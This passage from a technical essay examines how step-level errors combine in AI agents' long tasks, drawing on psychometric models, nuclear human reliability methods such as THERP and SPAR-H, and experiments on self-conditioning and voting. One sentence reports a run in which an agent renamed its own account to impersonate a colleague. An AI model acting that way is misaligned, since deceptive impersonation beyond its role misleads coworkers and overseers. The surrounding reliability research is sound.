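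A benchmark that scores only final success therefore measures the product of the components' success probabilities for each task, but not the individual factors. To measure one factor, a benchmark has to start the agent with the earlier parts already correct, for example by telling a coding agent which function is faulty and asking it only to repair that function. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their permitted tools, does this. It tests whether a model picks the right skill for a request and, on separate requests with the right skill supplied, whether it chooses the right tools. Multiplying the two average success rates gives less than 15% for every model.

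*FORTIS* calls that product an optimistic upper bound, because a wrong first choice could cause further errors. But the product of two averages can also be too low. If half of all requests pass both stages and the other half fail both, each stage's average is 50% and the product is 25%, while the true success rate is 50%. Whitely avoided this problem by using the same items for every subtask.

Success on the parts does not guarantee success on the whole, either. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), models applied pairs of skills to the same inputs, in two successive calls or in a single call. On the digit tasks, mean accuracy was 88% to 100% with two calls and 0.9% to 6.4% with one. For those single calls, Embretson and Yang's first parameter would be only a few per cent. An agent's successive steps are more like the separate calls, so this failure casts more doubt on dividing a single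 step into components than on applying the product rule across steps.

### What one difficulty number hides

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to AI results on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks. It estimated difficulty only from which models solved which tasks, then compared it with human working time on METR's tasks. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of time ($R^2 = 0.81$), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much working time. The resulting time horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven.

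The relationship was weaker on Cybench, a set of security challenges, where $R^2$ was 0.45, although 92.3% of predicted times fell between half and twice the recorded human time. That comparison left out challenges that no model had solved. The fit on METR's tasks may be stronger partly because those tasks vary enormously in length.

A straight line in log time is informative about how steps combine, at least if the number of steps $n$ is proportional to human time. If every step added the same amount of difficulty, as in a simple version of Fischer's model, difficulty would rise with time itself. Now suppose instead that the agent must pass $n$ steps, each of difficulty $b$, and has the same ability on all of them. The ability it needs for a 50% chance of success is

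$$\theta = b - \ln\big(2^{1/n} - 1\big) \approx b + \ln n + 0.37 ,$$

which rises with the logarithm of $n$. In Hilton's hardest-subtask model, the difficulty is simply $\ln n_T$. The finding therefore counts against adding equal step difficulties, but it fits both equal slips and a single hardest subtask.

The discrimination parameter would be at best weak evidence of whether a task has one hard component or many equal ones. If all abilities rise together, the two kinds of task differ in slope only about as much as Hilton's curve and Ord's do, and differences between benchmarks could easily hide such a gap. Liu and colleagues also counted a task as solved if at least half of METR's repeated runs succeeded, so an agent that solves a task in five of eight runs is scored the same as one that solves it every time.

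A single difficulty value also can't show which agents will struggle with an item. On the item with component difficulties −2 and 2, the conjunctive model gives an agent with abilities (3, 1) a 27% success rate and an agent with abilities (1, 3) a 70% success rate. On an item with the difficulties reversed, the two success rates swap. A model with one ability per agent and one difficulty per item must rank the two agents the same way on both items.

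For many purposes that loss may be small. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) fitted Rasch models to four coding benchmarks and used them to predict the results of agents left out of the fit. On SWE-bench Verified, a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time, compared with 85% when predictions used only each task's average success rate. They predicted each new agent's ability by adding separate scores for its model and scaffold, so a good scaffold could compensate for a weaker model. That doesn't show whether steps within a task compensate for one another. If agents' component abilities rise together, a single difficulty value per task can rank outcomes well even when every component must succeed.

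### Fitting more than one component to AI results

Several projects have estimated separate skills for language models. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies DINA to benchmark results, and *From Scores to Skills* (2025) uses an expert-written Q-matrix for financial questions. *SkillEval* (2026) estimates skills from 36 million responses by 3,811 models. These projects analyse answers to questions rather than long runs by agents.

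In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare conjunctive models with a single-difficulty model in a setting closer to that of agents. They gave language models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 planning questions of eight types, such as which actions are possible in a given state and whether a state can ever be reached. The language models answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or inside an agent scaffold that let them keep notes in files.

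| Model of the results | Error on held-out answers (log loss) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, one difficulty | 0.3571 | 84.7% |
| Two components, added | 0.3528 | 84.7% |
| Two components, multiplied | 0.3249 | 86.1% |

The model that multiplies two components predicts the held-out answers modestly better than the single-difficulty model. On average (geometric mean), it assigns a probability of 72.3% to the actual outcome, compared with 70.0% for the single-difficulty model.

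The weak result for addition is not evidence against compensation. Huang and colleagues use the additive formula $\sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - d)$, in which only the sum of the two abilities matters, so it is no more expressive than the single-difficulty model. A fair comparison would use the standard compensatory model, which lets each question weight the two abilities differently.

Huang and colleagues also report that the multiplied model scores best on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises every extra parameter by the logarithm of the sample size. Their published values imply a sample size of nine, but the data contain more than ten thousand answers, and with ten or more the criterion would favour the single-difficulty model. The held-out comparison is the better evidence, and it supports using two components more clearly than multiplying them.

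Larger models and step-by-step reasoning improved the first component, which covers judging which actions are possible and what they would change, but barely changed the second, which covers what can be reached and what must happen on the way. For seven of the eight models on which the agent scaffold worked, it did not raise overall accuracy above that of step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B still failed nearly all the questions that were hardest on the second component.

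## How safety engineers estimate the error probability of each human step

In human reliability analysis, nuclear engineers split an operator's task into steps, estimate an error probability for each and combine the estimates. Accidents are too rare to provide data like the thousands of exam answers from which psychologists can estimate how hard a component is. The combined estimates supply the human part of a plant's risk assessment, alongside estimates of how often pumps and valves fail.

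Swain and Guttmann's method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), grew out of the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which assessed accident risks at US commercial nuclear plants. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) describes a plan to expand the study's human error analyses into a general guide. Swain and Guttmann published a draft of the guide, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, in 1980, and the final version followed in 1983.

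### A THERP analysis, step by step

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) works through an example in which operators respond to a small leak of reactor coolant.

The analyst begins with a task analysis. They visit the plant, have operators talk through the procedure, and then list each action and the errors that seem likely. These include errors of omission, such as skipping an instruction, and errors of commission, such as misreading a display or turning the wrong switch. The control-room part of the example has 27 possible errors.

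The analyst next draws an event tree, which splits at each possible error into a success branch and a failure branch. Each probability is conditional on the outcomes of earlier steps. The analyst usually follows only the path on which every step succeeds, so the calculation uses the product rule. Engineers who know the plant then decide which errors matter. In the example, they kept nine, dismissed 16 as harmless to the system and set two aside for separate study.

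The handbook's tables give a nominal probability for each error. Skipping an item in a long written procedure without tick boxes has a probability of 0.01, as does misreading a graph. Misreading a digital display has a probability of 0.001. Each figure has an uncertainty range, typically from a third of the figure to three times it. Bell and Swain admit that most of the figures are extrapolations from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that the ranges are based on judgment.

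The analyst then adjusts for performance shaping factors, which are conditions that make errors more or less likely. In the example, moderately high stress multiplies the error probability by two for simple actions and by five for monitoring tasks. The probability of misreading the graph that shows safe combinations of pressure and temperature therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.05. A second operator would catch about half of these mistakes, which reduces the probability of an uncorrected misreading to 0.02625.

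| Error | Nominal probability | Final probability | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the pressure–temperature graph | 0.01 | 0.0263 | 31% |
| Misreading the pressure chart | 0.006 | 0.0155 | 18% |
| Skipping an instruction (three places) | 0.01 each | 0.0102 each | 36% |
| Misreading the water-tank level | 0.003 | 0.0076 | 9% |
| Misreading the temperature | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 3% |
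| Choosing the wrong valve switch, or turning it the wrong way | 0.001 each | 0.001 each | 2% |

The operators have a 91.8% chance of success. Two reading steps account for half the risk of failure and seven other errors account for the rest, so the example lies between agent A, whose slips are equally likely, and agent B, which has a single hard step. Misreading the graph is a bigger risk than skipping an instruction only because the analyst classified reading the graph as monitoring and applied the larger stress multiplier.

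Last, the analyst considers recovery, meaning anything that could reveal an error in time to correct it. An alarm sounds when the water tank runs low, and the operators would miss it 5% of the time if ten alarms were sounding. Including the alarm raises the estimated probability of success to 92.7%. Bell and Swain leave most recovery factors until this stage because a sequence that looks safe without them needs no further analysis.

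They also calculate that a digital pressure display and a clearer graph would together raise the chance of success from 92.7% to 95.8%. To get the same improvement by cutting all nine error probabilities by the same proportion, the plant would have to reduce each by more than two fifths.

### Dependence between errors

The second operator in this example is not an independent check. With independent errors, both operators would misread the graph with a probability of $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$, about a tenth of the figure that Bell and Swain use. THERP has five levels of dependence, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that one formula covers them all:

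$$P(\text{second error} \mid \text{first error}) = a + (1-a)k .$$

Here $k$ is the probability of the second error if the two errors are independent, and $a$ is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1.

A short event tree shows how much $a$ can matter. Suppose an operator must work out which of a plant's steam generators is leaking and then close three valves. The diagnosis is wrong 10% of the time, and each valve step fails 0.2% of the time. The whole task fails with probability $1 - 0.9 \times 0.998^3 = 10.5\%$, and the diagnosis accounts for 95% of the risk. Now suppose a colleague repeats the diagnosis, and the operator corrects any error the colleague catches.

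| Dependence | $a$ | THERP's formula | Colleague also wrong, given a wrong diagnosis | Whole task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | $k$ | 10% | 1.6% |
| Low | 0.05 | $(1+19k)/20$ | 14.5% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 0.143 | $(1+6k)/7$ | 22.9% | 2.9% |
| High | 0.5 | $(1+k)/2$ | 55% | 6.1% |
| Complete | 1 | $1$ | 100% | 10.5% |

If the colleague checked the valves instead, even a fully independent check would only reduce the failure rate to 10.0%.

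Dependence between steps makes checks less effective, but for a given error rate it also makes a run without errors more likely, as the clustering of errors does in agents' runs. THERP's formulas cover only positive dependence. Herberger and Boring (2016) point out in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that dependence can also be negative, meaning that an error makes later success more likely, for example by putting the operator on guard.

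Swain and Guttmann chose the values of $a$ without a documented basis and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used the original values unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates of $a$ for eight pairs of actions, using student operators who raised a simulated reactor's power from 2% to 50%. The estimates ranged from 0.20 to 1.00.

Those estimates are probably too high. Each pair had at most 16 trials and only one or two joint failures, and the list includes only pairs with a joint failure. Yang and Park also set $k$ at 0.001, although the students got the first action of a pair wrong in 6% to 33% of trials. In the pair with the lowest estimate, students who failed the first action failed the second about 20% of the time. If 20% of all students would have failed the second action regardless of the first, the degree of dependence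 is zero. Weak students may also fail both actions without one error causing the other, much as shared difficulty can make an agent's errors cluster.

### HEART and SPAR-H

THERP takes a lot of work, and later methods have fewer categories. In the 1980s, the British engineer Jeremy Williams introduced HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, in which the analyst matches a whole task to one of a few generic types. Each type has a nominal error probability $P_0$, from 0.00002 for responding to a system command with the help of an automated supervisory system to 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task performed at speed. A complex task that demands much understanding and skill has a value of 0.16. The analyst then adjusts $P_0$ for conditions that promote errors:

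$$P = P_0 \times \prod_i \big[(m_i - 1)A_i + 1\big] .$$

The multiplier $m_i$ is the most that condition $i$ can multiply the error probability, and $A_i$ is the analyst's judgment, from 0 to 1, of how fully the condition applies. A shortage of time has a multiplier of 11. If the analyst sets $A_i$ at 0.4, the shortage multiplies the error probability by five.

SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), makes the difference between kinds of step explicit. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* splits the probability of failure into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis means understanding what is happening and deciding what to do, and its nominal error rate is 0.01. Carrying out a known procedure has a nominal rate of 0.001. The analyst multiplies each rate by eight factors, such as available time, stress, complexity and training:

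$$P = P_0 \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_8 .$$

Boring and Blackman explain that the multipliers usually stand for nominal, degraded or severely degraded performance, and some for better-than-nominal performance. With several bad conditions the product could exceed 1, so for three or more adverse factors SPAR-H uses a different formula, in which $M$ is the product of the multipliers:

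$$P = \frac{P_0 M}{P_0(M-1)+1} .$$

The corrected formula multiplies the odds of an error by $M$, which is equivalent to adding $\ln M$ to an item's difficulty in the Rasch model. It therefore treats poor conditions as making a single step harder, while the event tree still multiplies success probabilities across steps.

SPAR-H thus assumes that diagnosis is ten times as error-prone as action, but in a long task, many actions can together carry more risk than one diagnosis. At the nominal rates, the diagnosis carries 67% of the risk in a task with one diagnosis and five actions. With eleven actions, the actions together carry more risk than the diagnosis, and with a hundred, the diagnosis carries only 9%.

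The tenfold gap is weak evidence that thinking steps are harder, because it is built into the method. Bell and Swain noted in 1983 that engineers had little data on errors of interpretation and decision-making. Their handbook uses a separate model for diagnosis, in which the probability of error depends on the time since the first clear sign of trouble.

### What IDHEAS changes

The NRC has since developed IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021), in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, set out its general form. The version for assessing particular events, IDHEAS-ECA, replaces SPAR-H's two kinds of step with five functions, which the NRC lists as detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. An action can fail through any function it needs, or because time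 runs out:

$$1-P = (1-P_t)\times\prod_j(1-P_j) .$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available, and $P_j$ is the probability that function $j$ fails. This model is conjunctive, like the one in Embretson and Yang's work on exams, but its components lie within a single action.

IDHEAS-ECA also adds the effects of most conditions, whereas SPAR-H multiplies them. Two conditions that would separately raise the error rate by factors of 2 and 5 together raise it by a factor of 10 in SPAR-H, but by $1 + (2-1) + (5-1) = 6$ in IDHEAS-ECA. Multiplying therefore concentrates more of a task's estimated risk in the worst steps, where several bad conditions coincide.

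### Tests with real crews

Earlier benchmarks of these methods compared their estimates with one another, while the International HRA Empirical Study compared them with what crews did. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* emphasises this difference. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) reports that analysts made predictions for 14 licensed crews working in the simulator of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts took part. According to the NRC, they assessed nine actions in accidents where a steam generator tube ruptured and four in accidents where the plant lost its feedwater.

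In the simple version of the tube rupture, one of the 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator in time. Seven crews failed in the complex version, where a steam-line break had removed the radiation readings that normally reveal the rupture. The display mattered even more for a later action, closing a valve to stop a leak. All seven crews whose indicator wrongly showed the leaking valve as closed missed the five-minute limit, while none of the seven with a correct indicator did. Both groups had to take the same physical action, so the difficulty was in noticing that it was needed.

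The methods broadly gave higher error probabilities to harder actions, but many estimates for the hardest ones were too low. The study provided much less evidence about slips. If none of the 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence), so the result can't distinguish an estimate of 0.001 from one of 0.1. Simulator studies of this size can find hard steps, but they can't check the small probabilities that THERP and SPAR-H assign to routine ones.

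Most methods in the Halden study had only one team, so a poor prediction could have come from the method or from the people using it. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) explains that a later study at a US plant simulator could separate the two because several teams applied each method. Teams using the same method still reached different results, so an estimate for a single step depends partly on who makes it. The results differed partly because the teams expected the crew to face different conditions. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* attributes such differences to a lack of clear guidance.

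### The objection from context

Ed Dougherty argued in 1990 that the first generation of these methods treated operators too much like pumps, each with its own failure rate. Erik Hollnagel went further, arguing that people err because of the situation they are in and that isolated steps have no error probability an analyst could look up. In his method, CREAM, analysts first assess the situation and then use that assessment to determine how much control the operator has. The error probability is between 0.001 and 0.1 for an operator with "tactical" control, who follows known procedures, and between 0.1 and 1 for one with "scrambled" control, who does little or no planning.

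The valve result at Halden supports Hollnagel's argument, since one false indicator raised the failure rate from zero to 100%. Defenders of the older methods can answer that performance shaping factors are meant to represent such conditions, and that every probability in an event tree is already conditional on the situation. But that defence works only if the analyst foresees the false indicator. In ATHEANA, a method the NRC developed in the 1990s, analysts search for combinations of plant conditions and human factors that make an error likely, including errors in which operators take harmful actions that no procedure calls for.

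Both sides can keep the product rule, but Hollnagel's objection means they can't treat "hard" as a permanent property of a step. An agent may edit a file correctly nearly every time, yet almost always fail at the edit once it has misunderstood the fault. Its failures would then occur at a step that seems easy.

### What carries over to AI agents

Most work combining language models with human reliability analysis uses the models to help analysts. *KRAIL* (2024) uses a language model to help estimate human error probabilities from IDHEAS data, and Hildebrandt warns in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* that such models can invent assumptions about the plant. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* instead applies ideas from safety-critical engineering to agents. It scores 14 models on twelve measures of consistency,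 robustness, predictability and safety, but these describe an agent's overall behaviour, not the error probability of each step.

The event tree works best for agent tasks with a fixed procedure, such as the cockpit emergencies in *AeroCopilotBench*. Most agents choose their own steps, so there is no list of steps to analyse before the run. Bell and Swain also assume that staff act in what they believe to be the plant's interest, and they seldom consider actions outside the procedure. Their analysis would not cover an agent that renames its own account to impersonate a colleague, as in the run described by Wang and colleagues.

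THERP's tabled probabilities and its multipliers for stress or protective clothing don't apply to AI agents. However, researchers can measure an agent's error rates directly by having it attempt the same step from the same state many times. About 3,000 attempts without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.001. Simulator studies could not have human crews repeat a step that many times. Researchers can also use repeated attempts to measure multipliers instead of setting them by judgment, for instance by changing the length of the agent's history or the clarity of an error message.

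Dependence is as important for agents as for operators, because a second sample from the same model is often the easiest check to add. THERP's formula can be used to measure how strongly repeated runs tend to fail together. The degree of dependence between two runs of a task is 0 for agent A and 1 for agent C. If failures come from scattered hard steps, each with even odds of failure, and a single run succeeds half the time, it is about 0.41, close to THERP's "high" level. Two separate runs can't influence each other, so this dependence comes entirely from the difficulty they share. When an agent rereads its own work within a run, it also sees the reasoning that led to the error, which may increase the dependence. Adding more copies of one model may not add independent checks, and the Gradient Institute lists "monoculture collapse" among the ways multi-agent systems fail.

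Errors within a run are also dependent. Wang and colleagues report that after an unusual tool call, the next call is 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual, controlling for model and task. They model recovery as possible at every step while an error remains, whereas Bell and Swain's example has a single alarm. In an illustrative case, an uncorrected error makes the run fail with probability 0.05 at each step. Half of all errors then end in failure if the agent has a 0.05 chance of repairing the error at each step, but only a tenth do if that chance is 0.45.

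## Experiments with long runs of easy steps

An agent that gets a step right 3,000 times in a row, starting fresh each time, may still get it wrong more often late in a long run. To test whether length has this effect, researchers make every step easy and vary only the number of steps. They also give the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs, because otherwise a long task could fail because of a missing fact or a bad decision.

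### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The main experiment used two families of openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model made 100 runs and had to state each new total without first writing out any reasoning.

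All but the two smallest models almost always got the first turn right. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. If the chance of a first error were the same on every turn, it would have to exceed 4.5% to produce that result.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so one early mistake didn't lower every later score. Later sums were slightly harder, though, because the total tends to grow to several hundred by turn 100. About a tenth of answers also broke the required format. Qwen3-8B did so more often, because it wrote out the whole sum where only the result was allowed.

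Keeping a running total seems to be the weak point. The models were almost perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added two given numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined.

### Planting errors in the history

Later turns could be less accurate because the history is longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

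When the history was fully correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone lowered their accuracy. This effect shrank as models got larger, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Planting errors in the history lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models, and accuracy fell as the number of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the likeliest continuation of a text will tend to continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

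The researchers chose which histories contained errors, so the result is direct evidence that errors cause further errors, unlike the clustering that Rahman and colleagues found in real runs. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a related effect in seven open models on difficult multiple-choice questions. When the conversation already contained wrong answers, more than 75% of the models' own wrong answers repeated one of those, although some would have matched by chance.

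However, self-conditioning can't explain why so few runs stay free of errors, because a run's history contains no errors until the first one occurs. So Qwen3-32B's failures to reach turn 15 without a mistake must have another cause, such as the growing history or the difficulty of keeping a running total. Like other cascades, self-conditioning lowers the success rate only when a run could still succeed after its first error.

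### Reasoning before each answer

When the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, errors in the history no longer had much effect on their accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have worked out each turn more independently.

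Prompting Gemma3 models to reason did not eliminate self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking. Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns helped, but this approach relies on each new total depending only on the previous total and the new number.

Reasoning may not protect a model from every kind of earlier error. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models saw a wrong draft solution to the puzzle of making 24 from four numbers. Even when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it did much worse than without a draft. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered. A wrong draft solution to the same problem may be more misleading than wrong answers to earlier steps, so this result limits Sinha and colleagues' finding but doesn't contradict it.

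Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Even the largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. Among models using reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for xAI's Grok 4 and 120 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four.

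Very small differences in step accuracy can produce gaps this wide. A model with step accuracy $p$ completes tasks of length $H = \ln s / \ln p$ at success rate $s$. At $s = 0.5$, raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the length from 69 steps to 138. At $s = 0.8$, GPT-5's 2,176 steps correspond to a step accuracy of 99.99%, and Claude Sonnet 4's 432 steps to 99.95%.

### Success rates that fall faster than an exponential

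The formula holds only if $p$ does not change with the length of the task. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with three kinds of repetitive problem. In the simplest, the model replaced each letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet. In the second, it added two long numbers. In the third, it multiplied strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics that combine according to a short table of rules. They tested five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools and usually on 100 problems of each length.

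In all 19 combinations of model and task, success fell more sharply with length than the exponential curve of a constant hazard. Accuracy stayed high on short problems and then collapsed around a certain length, which ranged from 7 to 344 steps. Hou and colleagues describe the curves with the formula

$$P(N) = \exp\left(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}\right) .$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps, $\beta_0$ is the error rate for a single step, and $\alpha$ is the factor by which each additional step raises the error rate per step. If $\alpha = 1$, the curve is exponential. The fitted values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1.003 to 1.10, and even a value near the bottom of that range makes a large difference. If $\alpha = 1.01$ and the model completes half of all 100-step tasks, it completes 81% of 50-step tasks and 2% of 200-step tasks, whereas an exponential would give 71% and 25%. Several other steep curves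 fitted about as well, so the data give no reason to prefer this formula.

Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps are not independent. Their data rule out a constant hazard, but errors could still be independent and simply more likely in longer tasks. Clustering alone would leave more answers error-free for a given number of errors. Because the researchers scored only whole answers, the curves don't show whether the errors came late or were spread throughout. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so the model's full reply was about ten times as long as $N$ suggests.

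Splitting a task also tests whether the hazard is constant. If it is, doing the two halves separately doesn't raise the chance of success, because $P(N/2)^2 = P(N)$. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied Pauli strings in parts, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of this benefit because it often combined the parts wrongly. Even when every part was correct, it did so 18% of the time with two parts and 24% with three.

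*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tests newer models on an even simpler task, copying a string made of two symbols. The strings ranged from 128 to about 4,000 symbols, and every model became less accurate as the strings got longer. Among strings of the same length, accuracy was lower for those that repeated a short pattern more often. The models may have lost track of their position among the similar passages, in which case copying a symbol can be harder in some strings than in others.

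In the letter task, however, every letter needs the same kind of replacement, and the error rate still rises with length. This pattern fits neither a constant chance of a slip at each step nor a few hard steps.

### Which part of a step goes wrong

A single error rate can hide large differences between parts of a step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts separately while Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records without writing out any reasoning. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared in the run, the model had to report a duplicate instead of the code and sum. All its earlier answers, right or wrong, stayed in its history.

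The counter was never wrong in 20 runs. The error rate for codes and sums stayed at about 0.4% per record, but the hazard for duplicates rose from 0.19% before record 200 to 1.1% after it.

Most of that rise seems to come from the work getting harder. Late in a run, the model had to recognise codes from 150 or 300 records earlier, and it missed 28 of 160. When a code returned after only 5 or 40 records, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half of the run and 4 of 100 in the second. It also mistook new codes for old ones once in the first half and 39 times in the second, although the two halves had similar numbers of new codes. This may be because it had more old codes to confuse them with. So a hazard can rise with position even if the model handles a step of fixed difficulty as well as before.

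Self-conditioning probably doesn't explain the whole rise either. When Serval counted only the steps before a run's first error of any kind, the rate of duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Larger models did better. After record 173, all 20 runs with the 8-billion-parameter model made duplicate errors, compared with 2 of the 20 with the 32-billion-parameter version.

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The counter now failed in all 20 runs and was wrong on 63% of lines, while errors on codes and sums did not clearly change. Adding a list of the codes seen so far reduced duplicate errors but also made the counter fail in every run. *Beyond pass@1* similarly found that adding an agent's growing notes to every turn did not improve long-task results for any of the ten models tested, though writing the notes also used up some of the agent's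 steps.

In another test, Serval added ten to the counter in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value. This cascade differs from self-conditioning because the model still added one correctly each time. None of those later turns would be an error by Sinha and colleagues' measure, even though every later count was wrong.

Reminding the model of the true count before each record corrected its counter within two records in all 20 runs. Such reminders also prevented every counter error when the irrelevant text was present, while neutral text of the same length left errors in 19 of 20 runs. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable, and in 5 of 15 runs the counter never became correct again. The experimenter supplied the true count each time, but a deployed agent would need another reliable source for it. All these interventions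 used one small model without reasoning, so the results may not apply to stronger agents.

### A million moves without an error

If a long history makes errors more likely, one remedy is to leave it out of each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, a system that made all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly. For each move, MAKER made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering. Each call gave the model only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks increased.

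MAKER requests replies for each move until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes. It discards replies that are too long or break the required format. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

Suppose each reply is independently right with probability $p$ and, in the worst case, all wrong replies agree. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

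$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k} .$$

This is because swapping right and wrong throughout any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the swapped one.

With an error rate of one in 1,000, requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake from almost zero to 35%. A lead of three, which MAKER used, raises it to 99.9%. At this error rate, each additional vote in the required lead allows a task about a thousand times as long. Even with an error rate of one in ten, a lead of eight would give a 98% chance of solving the puzzle.

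Voting can lower accuracy if the wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If a reply is right only 40% of the time and all the wrong replies agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right move to 23%. Voting also requires errors to be independent from one reply to the next. If the model always gives the same wrong answer on one move in a thousand and never errs on the others, its average error rate is still one in a thousand, but voting will pick the wrong answer on each of those moves, and a million-move puzzle contains about a thousand of them. Voting therefore works well against slips but fails at a hard step where most replies agree on the same wrong answer.

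Before the full run, the researchers tried each of 10,000 random moves twice and found none on which both replies were wrong. This was weak evidence that errors were independent. At an error rate of about one in 1,000, even independent errors would coincide in only about one in a hundred samples of this size, and the sample could easily have missed a few rare hard moves.

The full run did contain some hard steps. If all moves had been equally error-prone, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves. The number of such moves was much higher when the researchers counted long and badly formatted replies, and discarding those replies reduced it. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. The paper reports no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder than the rest, so even a task of nearly uniform steps can contain steps that are hard for a particular model.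 In Checkers Jumping, another puzzle with simple rules, *LEAD* found that a few hard steps caused most of the errors.

Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, where taking a majority vote at each turn of the running total barely improved Gemma3 12B's results. The votes probably tended to repeat the same errors because they all came from the same history, including any mistakes already in it, whereas MAKER's separate calls shared no such history.

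### What easy steps leave out

Length alone can make a model fail, but these experiments can't show how often that happens in real work, because the researchers removed hard steps and most of the choices an agent has to make. A coding agent must decide which file to open, may have several good ways to proceed, and could write a short program to add numbers or move disks. The error rate per dictionary lookup is therefore weak evidence of the error rate per edit or command.

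A real environment can also reveal mistakes, as when a test fails after a bad edit, and it can preserve their effects. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the self-conditioning experiments used planted histories with no environment. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, removing the record of the deletion may stop it from imitating the mistake, but the file is still missing and the agent no longer has a record of why. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which agents retried from a history without the failed step. They repeated the failed call more often than under the other conditions, and their success rate did not improve.

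Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three benchmarks. They estimated that something similar occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and 33% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In one WebShop run, for example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may also repeat itself because it has reached a step it can't do, so these percentages don't show how many failures were cascades.

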